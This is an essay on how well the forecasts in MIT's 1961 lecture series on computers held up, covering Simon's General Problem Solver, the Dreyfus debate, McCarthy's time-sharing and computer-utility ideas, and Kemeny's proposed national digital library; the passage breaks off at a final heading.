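# How the forecasts of the 1961 MIT lectures on computers held up

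## What were the 1961 MIT lectures, and how can their forecasts be scored?

In 1961 the School of Industrial Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked the institute's centenary with eight lectures on what computers would become and what managers, scientists and teachers might do with them. The series, "Management and the Computer of the Future", ran from 9 March to 22 May with a grant from the computer maker IBM. Each speaker faced two discussants, several of them as eminent as the speaker. The lectures are a good test of technological forecasting because the participants knew the machines at first hand, spoke in front of critics, and left a published record that is now 65 years old.

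### The programme and the book

Computers and Automation (1961), a trade magazine, printed the full programme in its April issue. The table follows that programme except in the row for 16 May.

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Discussants in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Alan Perlis, Carnegie Institute of Technology | Computers in education | Peter Elias, J. C. R. Licklider |
| 13 March | Jay Forrester, MIT | Managerial decisions as a feedback system | Charles Holt, Ronald Howard |
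| 22 March | Herbert Simon, Carnegie Institute of Technology | Computer simulation of human thinking | George Miller, Marvin Minsky |
| 27 March | John Kemeny, Dartmouth College | A library for the year 2000 | Robert Fano, Gilbert King |
| 5 May | C. P. Snow, British author | Scientists and decision making | Elting Morison, Norbert Wiener |
| 8 May | George Brown, University of California, Los Angeles | The changing structure of computer programs | Michael Barnett, Grace Hopper |
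| 16 May | John McCarthy, MIT (announced: Nicholas Metropolis, University of Chicago) | Time-sharing (announced: trends in computer design) | Gene Amdahl, John McCarthy |
| 22 May | John Pierce, Bell Telephone Laboratories | What computers can do better | Walter Rosenblith, Claude Shannon |

The programme listed McCarthy only as a discussant of Metropolis's talk on computer design. The book of the lectures has no Metropolis lecture and instead has one by McCarthy on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly between them. It is unclear why Metropolis dropped out, but McCarthy presumably took over his date. *The MAC System*, a progress report from MIT's later time-sharing project, cites McCarthy's lecture by title and describes his views as largely the consensus of a committee that had just finished studying future computing needs. His forecast was therefore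 close to an institutional position.

Some of the discussants would also soon have the means to make forecasts come true. Licklider was then at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. In 1962 he became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he funded MIT's Project MAC. A forecast by someone who will soon control funding is partly a plan, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight than it would be for a forecaster without that control.

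Martin Greenberger, who edited the lectures and discussions, taught at the School of Industrial Management and had worked with computers since about 1950. In 1964 he wrote his own article about the future of computing, *The Computers of Tomorrow*, for *The Atlantic*.

M.I.T. Press and Wiley jointly published the Greenberger volume in hardcover in 1962 as *Management and the Computer of the Future*, and a paperback with the same 340 pages followed as *Computers and the World of the Future*. Library catalogues give different dates for the paperback. Open Library lists a first paperback edition in 1964 and another edition in 1965, and the Australian library group CAVAL gives "1965, c1962". CiNii (the Japanese union catalogue) and the Computer History Museum both give 1962. Some cataloguers probably copied the copyright date and others the printing date. Citing the book as a 1965 work makes its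 1961 forecasts look four years more recent than they are.

Two of the talks are easy to find in something close to their original form. *Computers and Automation* printed Perlis's in April 1961, along with part of Simon's, which also carries the name of his collaborator Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation. The book is harder to get access to because HathiTrust, a shared digital library, lets people search its scans but not read them. Readers therefore know much of what the other speakers forecast from quotations by later writers, which are weaker evidence. Writers tend to quote lines that turned out strikingly right or foolish, and they often leave out the qualifications that followed. A handful of such quotations can show what a speaker said, but they aren't enough to compute a hit rate for the whole lecture.

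### Computing in 1961

Few people in 1961 had used a computer. Perlis counted a little over 100 in all American universities, up from fewer than 25 in 1955. Even a modest machine cost several times as much as a house. The Alwac III-E, described in the same issue of *Computers and Automation*, weighed 3,000 pounds and sold for $78,000.

Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, put the price of an IBM 7094, the large scientific computer MIT was running by 1963, at about $3.5 million. It had some 32,000 words of memory, roughly 150 kilobytes today, and performed about 350,000 additions a second. Under an arrangement with IBM in the early 1960s, MIT used its computer for one eight-hour shift, some forty other New England colleges used it for the second, and IBM used it for the third. IBM's president raced yachts, and the operators had orders to interrupt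 any running job when he needed handicaps calculated.

Users rarely sat at the machine. Under batch processing, the normal method, a computer ran programs one after another from a queue. A programmer punched the program onto cards and handed in the deck. In the MIT arrangement that Van Vleck describes, a smaller computer copied the cards to magnetic tape. The large computer then read one job at a time from the tape, gave that job the whole memory, and wrote the results to a second tape for the smaller computer to print. This kept an expensive machine busy but was hard on programmers, because a program seldom worked the first time and every correction meant joining the queue again.

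*A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959), an internal memo, put the wait for results at MIT at between 3 and 36 hours. Programmers adapted by having the computer print a large part of its memory after a failed run. A printout might list 1,000 values, of which the programmer needed about 20 but couldn't know beforehand which ones. Asking for them one at a time would have taken 20 runs of at least 3 hours each, or at least 60 hours, to find a single mistake.

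Giving each user a keyboard was the obvious remedy, but it looked far too expensive as long as the computer had to wait for the typist. According to Perlis's talk, a person at a console entered about two characters a second, and the computer needed about 150 millionths of a second to process each one. Keeping up with one typist therefore took only 0.03 per cent of the computer's time. The keyboards became affordable if the computer could do other people's work the rest of the time. Fernando Corbató and two colleagues at the MIT Computation Center began designing such a system in the spring of 1961, while the lectures were going on, and first demonstrated it in November.

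### How other old forecasts have fared

A score for the 1961 lectures is hard to interpret without knowing how well similar forecasts usually do. The closest comparison is *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate each item as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). An item passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed.

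About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were good, while no other field did much better than half. The panel rated cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive business use of computers among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. Albright attributes the success in computing to a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost that anyone could already see in 1967. The MIT speakers had seen less of this trend, but it would have helped them forecast how far computers would spread. It is much less obvious that a falling price per calculation could have helped anyone predict when a machine would reason like a person, so 80 per cent is not a fair benchmark for every lecture in the series.

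*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes problems with the overall figure too. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same 100 items were, so we can't tell how many of the successes were obvious at the time. Many items were also so vague that the judges interpreted them differently. Muehlhauser has better evidence of how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If they considered every item on the second list less likely than those on the first, they must have given each of the first 100 a probability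 above 83 per cent, yet fewer than half came true in time.

In 2022, a dispute arose over whether results like these are respectable. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* answered people who dismiss long-range forecasts, including those about advanced AI, by arguing that such forecasts have always failed. He commissioned the research group Arb to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers and score those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Of the predictions Arb could decide, Isaac Asimov got 44 per cent right, Arthur C. Clarke 47 per cent and Robert Heinlein 32 per cent. For the forecasts that had looked boldest at the time, Asimov's rate was 48 per cent and Heinlein's 6 per cent. Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre as a group but far from clueless.

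These percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting those as failures lowers Asimov's score to 35 per cent and Clarke's to 40. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, and the scores therefore test timing only loosely. Even a dated forecast can be hard to mark. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years from then, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. Arb still marked his prediction as wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected. Presumably the scorers took "space travel" to mean more than a few astronauts.

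Dan Luu, a software engineer, came to a much harsher verdict that September. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their predictions strictly. Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 and Patrick Dixon 10, while several others had been too vague to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent, and Luu's 7 per cent comes from the same list of predictions that one of them cited for that figure. The gap comes from what each scorer accepts, such as whether a partly true statement counts, or whether a device that exists in a laboratory counts as one that people use. Disagreement about the facts could hardly produce a gap that large. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for calling a record "fine".

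Luu found that the poor predictors applied one big idea, usually exponential growth, to fields they knew superficially. The better ones, including Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders, knew their subject deeply and learned from earlier mistakes. By that standard, most of the MIT speakers should have done well, at least when they kept to their own subjects. The evidence is thin, though, because Luu picked the successful group from memory, and people remember predictors who turned out to be right.

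### Outcome, route and date

Much of this trouble arises because a single mark combines several judgements. Albright's "Not Yet" is about timing, while the rest of the scale rates whether the forecast was good, and no mark shows whether an innovation arrived by the means its forecasters had in mind. It is better to give separate marks for the outcome (what would happen), the route (by what technical means) and the date (when).

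Suppose a speaker in 1961 had said, "By 1980 most travellers will book their flights from home, by dialling code numbers on the telephone." The outcome is right, since most travellers now book from home. The method is wrong, because they use websites and apps and hardly anyone dials codes. The date is also wrong, by twenty years or more. This forecast could count as a hit or a miss depending on how strict the scorer is, but either score would hide that the speaker understood what people would want and misjudged the technology that would supply it.

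Some sentences about the future are not predictions. "Airlines ought to let people book from home" is a proposal, and it does not become a failed forecast if the airlines refuse. "If every home had a terminal, people would book from home" is a conditional, and it does not predict that homes will have terminals. Engineers often mix proposals with forecasts. McCarthy's 1959 memo proposes cutting the wait for some kinds of work on one MIT machine to about a second. It also describes the scheme as pointing to "the way all computers will be operated in the future", which is a forecast with an outcome and a route but no date.

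Only forecasts that give a date are scored on timing. For these, the size of the error in years is more informative than a yes or no, because a two-year error is excellent for a forecast made four decades ahead but poor for one made three years ahead. Forecasts without a date are judged by how things stand in December 2026.

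## Did machines come to think as the speakers expected?

Herbert Simon's lecture of 22 March 1961 dealt mostly with what computers could already do. He had been writing programs with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw since the mid-1950s. In the part of the lecture that *Computers and Automation* printed, he and Newell treated it as settled that computers could simulate human thought. They said that a dozen or more programs performed tasks that require thinking in people, and did so in a roughly human way. Their examples included playing chess, proving theorems in geometry, composing music, designing electric motors and learning to read.

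Simon and Newell made the more unusual claim that a puzzle-solving program is a theory of human thinking "in a completely literal sense". Just as Newton's laws let an astronomer calculate where a planet will be next month, the program should generate the steps a person will take, which a psychologist can check against what the person does. By this standard, a program that reached the right answers by steps people don't take would be wrong as a theory of human thinking, even though it would be useful.

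### The General Problem Solver

Their main example was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon had described in 1959. It is an early example of symbolic AI, which is built from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. Simon conceded that GPS could not solve every problem, but he called it general because its methods did not depend on the subject. Once someone supplied the rules of logic or trigonometry, the same methods worked on either.

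GPS relied on means-ends analysis: find a difference from the goal, choose an action that reduces it, and repeat. It did this with three types of goal:

- To transform one situation into another, GPS finds a difference between them and sets the goal of reducing it.
- To reduce a difference, GPS recalls an operator (a type of action) that affects differences of that kind, and sets the goal of applying it.
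- To apply an operator, GPS checks whether the situation meets the operator's conditions. If it doesn't, GPS sets the goal of transforming the situation into one that does.

Applying an operator can start a new transformation inside the old one, so a long problem breaks down into smaller problems of the same form.

Simon explained this with a puzzle that a young woman had recently solved on a CBS television programme about MIT's centenary. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries. All six people start on the left bank and want to reach the right. The difference between the start and the goal is location, and the operator that changes location across water is a boat trip. The boat can't carry all six, so some must go first. Two cannibals can go, but two missionaries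 can't, because they would leave the third alone with three cannibals.

GPS then returns to its original goal. Four people still have to cross from the left bank, so a boat trip is still the relevant operator. But the boat is now on the right bank, so GPS must first solve the smaller problem of getting it back. It does this by having one cannibal paddle across.

The solution takes eleven crossings, and the sixth is the awkward one. After the fifth, one missionary and one cannibal remain on the left bank, and the only safe trip that doesn't undo the previous one brings another missionary and another cannibal back to join them. Earlier return trips brought back only one person, so a solver who just counts the people still to cross has little reason to choose this one. Simon and Newell reported that GPS had solved the puzzle after some reorganisation of the program, but without any new types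 of goal or method.

They were also adding a way to plan. To prove that cos²x + sin²x = tan x · cot x, the program could first ignore the details and treat the task as turning "an expression containing cos and sin" into "an expression containing tan and cot". If it solved this simplified problem, it could use the steps as an outline for solving the original.

### Testing the theory on people

To test GPS as a theory, Simon and Newell recorded people talking aloud as they solved problems and compared the recordings with the program's steps. Person and program often followed the same path for up to several minutes, setting the same subgoals and running into the same dead ends. Matching steps are better evidence than matching answers, because two solvers can easily reach the same answer in different ways. Simon and Newell had found no sign of thought processes very different from those in GPS,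 but admitted that they might not have known how to look. In some of the comparisons, a person worked through the program by hand instead of running it on a computer. The problems were also formal puzzles and proofs, which suit a program built from explicit rules.

They then applied the scheme more boldly, to a child learning to speak. Simon invited George Miller, an expert on language and a discussant that evening, to correct any mistakes. A child who can point to a ball on hearing "ball" already remembers the sound. To say the word, the child also needs a set of instructions for the muscles of the mouth and throat, which the remembered sound doesn't provide. The child has to try something, listen to the result and adjust the next attempt.

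Simon and Newell argued that blind trial and error would be too slow, so children must break words into parts and correct one part at a time. If a word has three sounds and the child can make 40 different ones, there are 64,000 possible combinations, but a child who can correct each sound separately needs at most 120 attempts. In GPS's terms, the difference is the mismatch between the child's "ball" and the adult's, and the operator is a change in the muscle instructions.

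Simon and Newell acknowledged that nobody had run this scheme on a computer. They argued that if the processes in GPS could describe both a student proving a theorem and a child learning to talk, there was no need to assume separate processes. This is weak support, since almost any learning by correction can be described as reducing a difference.

### The dispute with Hubert Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus was then a junior philosophy instructor at MIT. Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985) traces his quarrel with AI to students he shared with Marvin Minsky, the other discussant of Simon's lecture. The students told him AI researchers were about to solve the problems of understanding and perception he was teaching. Dreyfus, a follower of Martin Heidegger, believed that people understand the world through a background of everyday skills and practices that nobody can write down as rules. His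 first publication on AI was a half-page objection to a talk Simon gave in the spring of 1961, almost certainly this lecture.

The RAND Corporation, Newell's employer, later hired Dreyfus as a consultant to review Newell and Simon's work, and published his report over their objections (Brey 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965) argued that each branch of AI had started with a striking success and then stalled. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. That same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little result. John Pierce, who gave the last MIT lecture, on what computers should be doing,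 soon chaired the committee that wrote the 1966 ALPAC report. The report was so critical of machine translation that US funding for it collapsed.

Dreyfus's best argument was that early success with easy problems did not show that hard ones could be solved the same way. Researchers assumed that hard problems differ from easy ones only in degree, so that a program for puzzles was a first step towards a program for everything. Dreyfus thought that harder tasks often depend on seeing what matters without checking everything, which no one knew how to program. Someone betting on a horse can look at its past results, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner may decide the race. Such facts are endless, so a program that tries to check them all never finishes, and one with a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that matters. Dreyfus concluded that digital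 computers were close to their limit and that further progress in such areas needed an entirely different kind of machine.

Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people also miss the decisive fact about a horse, so Dreyfus was asking computers to be better than human. Papert's strongest objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as evidence that no method could work, and ignored the size of the computer. Dreyfus had treated chess as a different kind of problem from checkers, which computers already played well. Papert thought a plausible average number of legal moves was 30 in a chess position and 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead then means considering 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. The gap is huge, but it is one of quantity,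 and Papert asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

He also arranged a game between Dreyfus and a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that when he wrote that chess programs could not play even amateur chess, he was describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That was fair, although it is hard to see why he would have stressed their weakness if he had expected a strong program within two years.

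Dreyfus and Papert both had evidence that machines could succeed without thinking like people, which posed a difficulty for Simon and Newell's theory. Dreyfus noted that Simon and Newell's earlier program, the Logic Theorist, used human-style rules of thumb and proved 38 of 52 theorems from a well-known book on logic. A program by Hao Wang used no such rules and proved all 52 in under five minutes. Papert's example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which was not designed to imitate human thinking and had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

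Dreyfus was right that progress would be much slower than Simon expected, but wrong about digital computers. Today's AI runs on them, and a single AI chip performs over a billion times as many operations a second as MIT's IBM 7094 did. Dreyfus's own forecasts were no better than Simon's. He told *Science 85* that the matter would be settled within 20 years, and his hunch was that nobody would still be trying by then. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he presented his critique as "a view of a bygone period of history".

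### Simon's dated forecasts

Simon's reputation as a poor forecaster comes mainly from predictions he made elsewhere, because the printed part of the MIT lecture contains no dates. In a talk in November 1957, which he published with Newell the next year, he predicted that four things would happen within ten years. In 1960 and again in 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. American Heritage (2001) quotes the later version, with its deadline of 1985.

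| Forecast | Due | Met |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 2026, or 1996 on a generous reading |
| A computer writes music that critics consider of real aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | 1967 | Not met |
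| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Not met |

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. At that speed, Papert's 729 million sequences would take about four seconds. Simon had expected chess programs to succeed by using the kinds of shortcuts people use, so Papert's point about capacity was closer to what happened.

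When Simon's forecast about the theorem came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s but was little known outside the field. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and those clearly count. Simon's forecast was therefore either 29 or 59 years too early.

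The forecast about work had not come true by December 2026. AI can do much of what people do at a desk, but no machine can do everything a nurse or a plumber does.

Other forecasters of the period were also too early, though not all were as bold. J. C. R. Licklider, a discussant at the first MIT lecture, reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Minsky said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

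In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and that over a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Simon's forecast of twenty years fits this pattern, and so does Dreyfus's bet that the question would be settled by 2005. In a 2016 review of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he thought the famous quotations make the field look more overconfident than it was.

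The disappointment led to excessive pessimism. About 25 years after Simon and Newell published their list, a writer in The New York Review of Books called the ambition behind it as absurd as ever. By 1985, according to Science 85, many AI researchers thought computers would take hundreds of years to be able to handle any problem that people can. Four decades later, that estimate already looks far too long.

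### Outcome and route

The lecture implicitly forecast that programs would go on to solve the wider range of problems that people solve by thinking, and they largely have. The leading AI systems in December 2026 are language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can solve the missionaries puzzle, prove the trigonometric identity, and handle problems far beyond any that GPS could attempt.

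Simon was mostly wrong about how thinking machines would be built. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964) described the assumption behind AI research at the time, that if researchers observed and modelled human thinking closely enough, they could write instructions for a computer to do the same. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later contrasted this school, which took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, with a rival one that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Language models come from the rival school. They are trained by comparing their output with a target and adjusting billions of numbers to reduce the error, without anyone writing rules for how to solve a puzzle.

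Simon still deserves some credit. Many language models now write out intermediate steps and subgoals before they answer, much as the General Problem Solver did, though they learned to do this in training. His account of the child correcting its own speech is the part of his lecture closest to how these models learn.

The claim that programs are theories of thought is harder to judge, because the best recent test supports only half of it. In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, an existing language model that they had trained further on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, a far wider range than GPS ever covered. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data, and in nearly every experiment it did so better than the specialised models psychologists had built.

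Critics object that predicting a choice is different from explaining it. Centaur may arrive at the same choice as a person by a different process, and nobody can find a theory of the mind by reading its 70 billion learned numbers. Simon and Newell would probably have taken this objection seriously, since they compared the steps as well as the answers. Binz's team has partly addressed the problem by using Centaur as a guide. In one experiment, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple, readable model did not, and used them to improve the simple model.

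## Did computing become a public utility, and did the library go digital?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used his 1961 lecture to address the more immediate problem of how to let more people use a computer. He had first made his case in a memo dated 1 January 1959, when programmers at MIT were waiting hours or days for each result.

### The case for time-sharing

In the memo's section *A Quick Service Computer*, McCarthy argued that the first designers had misjudged how people would use computers, expecting them to run standard programs over and over on new data. In practice, most people wrote their own programs, and the first run without an error solved the problem. Most of the time spent solving a problem therefore went into finding errors, and waiting in the queue made this take much longer.

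Batch processing also wasted the machine's time. McCarthy assumed a 3-minute test run of a 500-instruction program. In that time the IBM 704 could execute 7 million instructions, enough to go through the program 14,000 times, but a programmer stepping through it to find the error would usually execute each instruction no more than 10 times. The machine spent most of the 3 minutes converting programs and numbers between formats, and reading and writing cards and tape. Programmers requested much of the output only because they couldn't ask a second question. At a keyboard they could look at one value, make a correction and try again while the program was fresh in their minds. McCarthy thought this would let people write and debug programs about five times as fast.

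The computer would have to serve other people while each user was thinking or typing. By Perlis's figures, one typist used only 0.03 per cent of the computer's time, so one machine could serve more than 3,000 people if typing were the only load.

But the computer also had to run their programs and switch between them. In a time-sharing system, a supervisory program stays in memory and gives each user's program a short turn. When memory is full, it copies one program out to a magnetic drum to make room for the next. Robert Fano, the director of Project MAC, published a record of one of his sessions in *The MAC System*. In 63 minutes at a terminal in June 1964, he used 1.3 minutes of computer time, or about 2 per cent, nearly 70 times the share needed for typing. Entering and filing one short program took 0.8 seconds of processing and 3.6 seconds of copying programs in and out of memory. MIT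 had 108 terminals by that October, but the system allowed only 24 users at once so that it could respond promptly.

McCarthy later said the major technical error in his 1959 ideas was underestimating the computer capacity that time-sharing would need. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), he wrote that he still didn't understand where all the computer time went.

### From proposal to working system

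By 1961 McCarthy wanted a machine large enough for all of MIT. According to *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a blog post by a reader of the lecture, it would have cost about $6 million and had a million words of memory, perhaps 50 million words of disk storage and a hundred or so terminals. That works out at $60,000 a terminal. The memory would have been about thirty times that of a standard IBM 7094.

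His discussants, Gene Amdahl and the computer pioneer John Mauchly, agreed that time-sharing was desirable and feasible, but MIT's management hesitated. The planning committee McCarthy chaired wanted to ask manufacturers for proposals, but its cautious cost estimates were very high, and IBM asked MIT to wait for an offer of its own. MIT's president then suggested a survey to find out whether computer users wanted time-sharing. McCarthy thought this was like asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels. He left for Stanford in 1962.

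Fernando Corbató's team had meanwhile started with a much smaller system. According to Walden and Van Vleck, it originally served four typewriter terminals from MIT's existing IBM 709. It kept users' programs and files on tape, reserved 5,000 of the machine's 32,000 words of memory for the supervisor, and still let ordinary batch jobs run. The system was a stable service by 1963, and Project MAC ran its copy until 1973.

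In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future* (1984), McCarthy recalled expecting time-sharing to be the dominant way of using computers by 1965. For universities, this was more than ten years too early. Stanford could buy a commercial system by 1965, but its undergraduates didn't switch from batch processing until 1976, and most other universities switched even later.

He blamed the delay partly on the extra capacity that time-sharing needed and partly on IBM. Except for one special model, IBM's main computers of the 1960s lacked the hardware for moving programs around in memory, which became standard only in the mid-1970s. He also admitted that his lecture had given no arguments for using time-sharing in business, though the benefits there were just as real. If a company kept its bills on tape, a clerk couldn't look up a customer's record directly and had to wait for the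 next run to correct a mistake.

### The computer utility

At the end of the lecture, McCarthy said that if "computers of the kind I have advocated" became the computers of the future, computing might someday be organised as a public utility, as the telephone system was. Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and some could sell services to others. He said the utility might become the basis of a new and important industry.

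Walter Bauer, of the aerospace firm Ramo-Wooldridge, had already made the comparison in 1958, when he suggested that organisations would buy time on a large shared computer much as households buy power and water. Fano later added that customers would gain more from shared programs and data, and from a place to keep their own files, than from the computing power itself.

Martin Greenberger examined the economics in his 1964 article for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about 30,000 additions, so computing already looked cheap. But sharing a computer among many small customers could raise the real cost to several times that. Computing, like electricity, also had to be produced at the moment of use, so a supplier would need enough equipment for the busiest hour.

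He thought the huge cost of the supervisory programs might favour a regulated monopoly. If private companies supplied the service instead, he thought one or two giant firms would probably dominate. He listed large computer users among the likely suppliers, along with computer and telephone companies. Including large users was a good guess, since Amazon, the largest supplier today, started as a bookseller.

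Greenberger also suggested that by 2000, barring unforeseen obstacles, an interactive computer service might be as common as the telephone. He was too early by years rather than decades. In August 2000 about 42 per cent of American households had internet access, according to the US Commerce Department, while about 94 per cent had a telephone.

At first the industry developed much as the two men had imagined. General Electric began selling time-sharing in 1965, using a system that John Kemeny had helped create at Dartmouth, and specialist firms such as Tymshare and CompuServe followed. In a paper for a 1970 conference in Bordeaux, McCarthy (1972) wrote that such services were very convenient for small scientific and engineering calculations, but were not yet reasonably priced for large ones and were only starting to be useful to business.

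Then computers became cheap enough for people to own. The Apple II of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981 gave each user an immediate response without time-sharing. McCarthy had called time-sharing the only affordable way to provide a quick response in his memo. That was true at 1959 prices, but not once a computer cost less than a car.

The idea of a computing utility came back once most of these computers were connected to the internet. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing capacity by the hour, a service now called cloud computing. Software divides each physical machine among several customers and gives each what looks like a separate computer. This is very close to what McCarthy meant by time-sharing. His Stanford colleague Lester Earnest said of the cloud, "That is still just time-sharing," according to Wikipedia's *John McCarthy (computer scientist)*.

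Amazon reported cloud sales of $107.6 billion for 2024. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. AI companies sell access to language models in a similar way, charging software developers for the amount of text a model reads and writes. Few customers could afford to own the hardware that the largest models need, so cost is again a reason to share machines.

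McCarthy was therefore right that computing would become a public utility in the commercial sense, since many organisations now buy it as a service and pay for what they use. He was only partly right about how this would happen, because most people reach the shared machines through a powerful computer of their own. The timing of his forecast can't be scored because "someday" is too vague.

Computing did not become a public utility in the legal sense. The American telephone system of 1961 was mostly a monopoly whose prices regulators controlled, whereas cloud companies compete and largely set their own prices. McCarthy would probably have been pleased, since he argued in 1970 that time-sharing was not a natural monopoly and wanted laws to protect competition.

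### How later writers quote the lecture

Histories of cloud computing often make McCarthy's forecast sound firmer than it was. Garfinkel (2011), in *The Cloud Imperative*, starts the quotation at "Computing may someday be organized as a public utility" and leaves out the condition before it. The Wikipedia biography keeps the connection with time-sharing but calls McCarthy perhaps the first to suggest the idea publicly, which overlooks Bauer.

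Leaving out McCarthy's condition changes how to judge his forecast against the 1980s. He described what might follow if large shared computers prevailed, but for about two decades personal computers did instead. That counts against his belief that time-sharing would dominate, but it doesn't refute the conditional forecast, which applies only if shared computers prevail. Without the condition, readers also can't tell that his forecast depended on a particular kind of machine.

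### McCarthy marks his own forecasts

McCarthy's Bordeaux paper is easier to judge because it is more specific. It describes a home terminal, with a keyboard and a screen, that would connect by telephone to a shared computer holding all books, newspapers, catalogues and airline schedules. In 2000 he republished it with footnotes on what had happened since, and claimed "quite a few prophet points". The table compares some of his verdicts with the situation today.

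| Forecast in 1970 | McCarthy's verdict in 2000 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A program suggests reading to suit each person's interests | Happened | Routine |
| Travellers book flights and hotels through the seller's own program | Happened | Routine |
| An adequate terminal costs $500 to $1,000 by 1975 | Took longer | Many computers cost less |
| Unwanted advertising disappears because programs filter it out | Had not really happened | Filters exist, but advertising pays for much of the web |
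| Factories make single objects for little more than mass-produced ones | Had not happened | True of only a few products |

McCarthy also listed what he had missed. He hadn't foreseen the personal computer or cheap printers. He had expected laser storage to replace magnetic disks, but the disks improved far more than anyone had imagined. And he hadn't considered how strongly publishers would resist being displaced, which turned out to matter most for the digital library.

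### Kemeny's library

Nine years before the Bordeaux conference, Kemeny had proposed something similar for scholars. In "A Library for 2000 A.D.", his lecture of 27 March 1961, he argued that university libraries could not keep up with the growth of research literature by adding shelves. Edward Freehafer, the director of the New York Public Library, described the plan a few weeks later in a speech based on a newspaper report. *What the Future of Libraries Looked Like in 1961* (2011), a blog post, reproduces his summary.

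Kemeny wanted one huge national research library. Instead of borrowing books, scholars would consult it by long-distance dialling and receive copies by cable. He thought the basic components were within reach of existing technology. He estimated that the library could be working in twenty years and would cost about $1 billion, roughly $11 billion in today's money. Eventually a computer would also search the literature, so that a doctor could get, within minutes, everything written about the side effects of tranquillisers.

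Kemeny expected storage tape to hold 645 book pages on about one square inch. At that density, a million books of 300 pages would need about 3,200 square feet of tape, a little more than the area of a tennis court. The best digital tape of the time held far less. A new system on the cover of the April 1961 *Computers and Automation* recorded 1,500 bits per inch in each of 16 channels on one-inch tape, or 24,000 bits per square inch, which is about two pages of text. Kemeny was presumably thinking of greatly reduced photographs of pages, which a reader could view but a computer of the time could not search.

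Freehafer liked the idea of quick answers but doubted that a computer would ever "accidentally stumble across something new and exciting", as a person browsing the shelves might. Programs that recommend books and articles now do much of this, though people disagree about how well.

J. C. R. Licklider had a more radical plan. According to CLIR's *Research on Concepts and Problems of Libraries of the Future* (2020), the Council on Library Resources gave his employer $162,258 for a study of future libraries, its largest award of fiscal year 1962. In the resulting book, *Libraries of the Future* (1965), Licklider objected to the printed page as a way to store knowledge. He wanted people to ask questions of the whole body of knowledge and have a computer help them work out the answers. Kemeny's plan resembles today's digital archives, which deliver documents, while Licklider's is closer to a language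 model that searches many documents and writes an answer.

### Why the books came late

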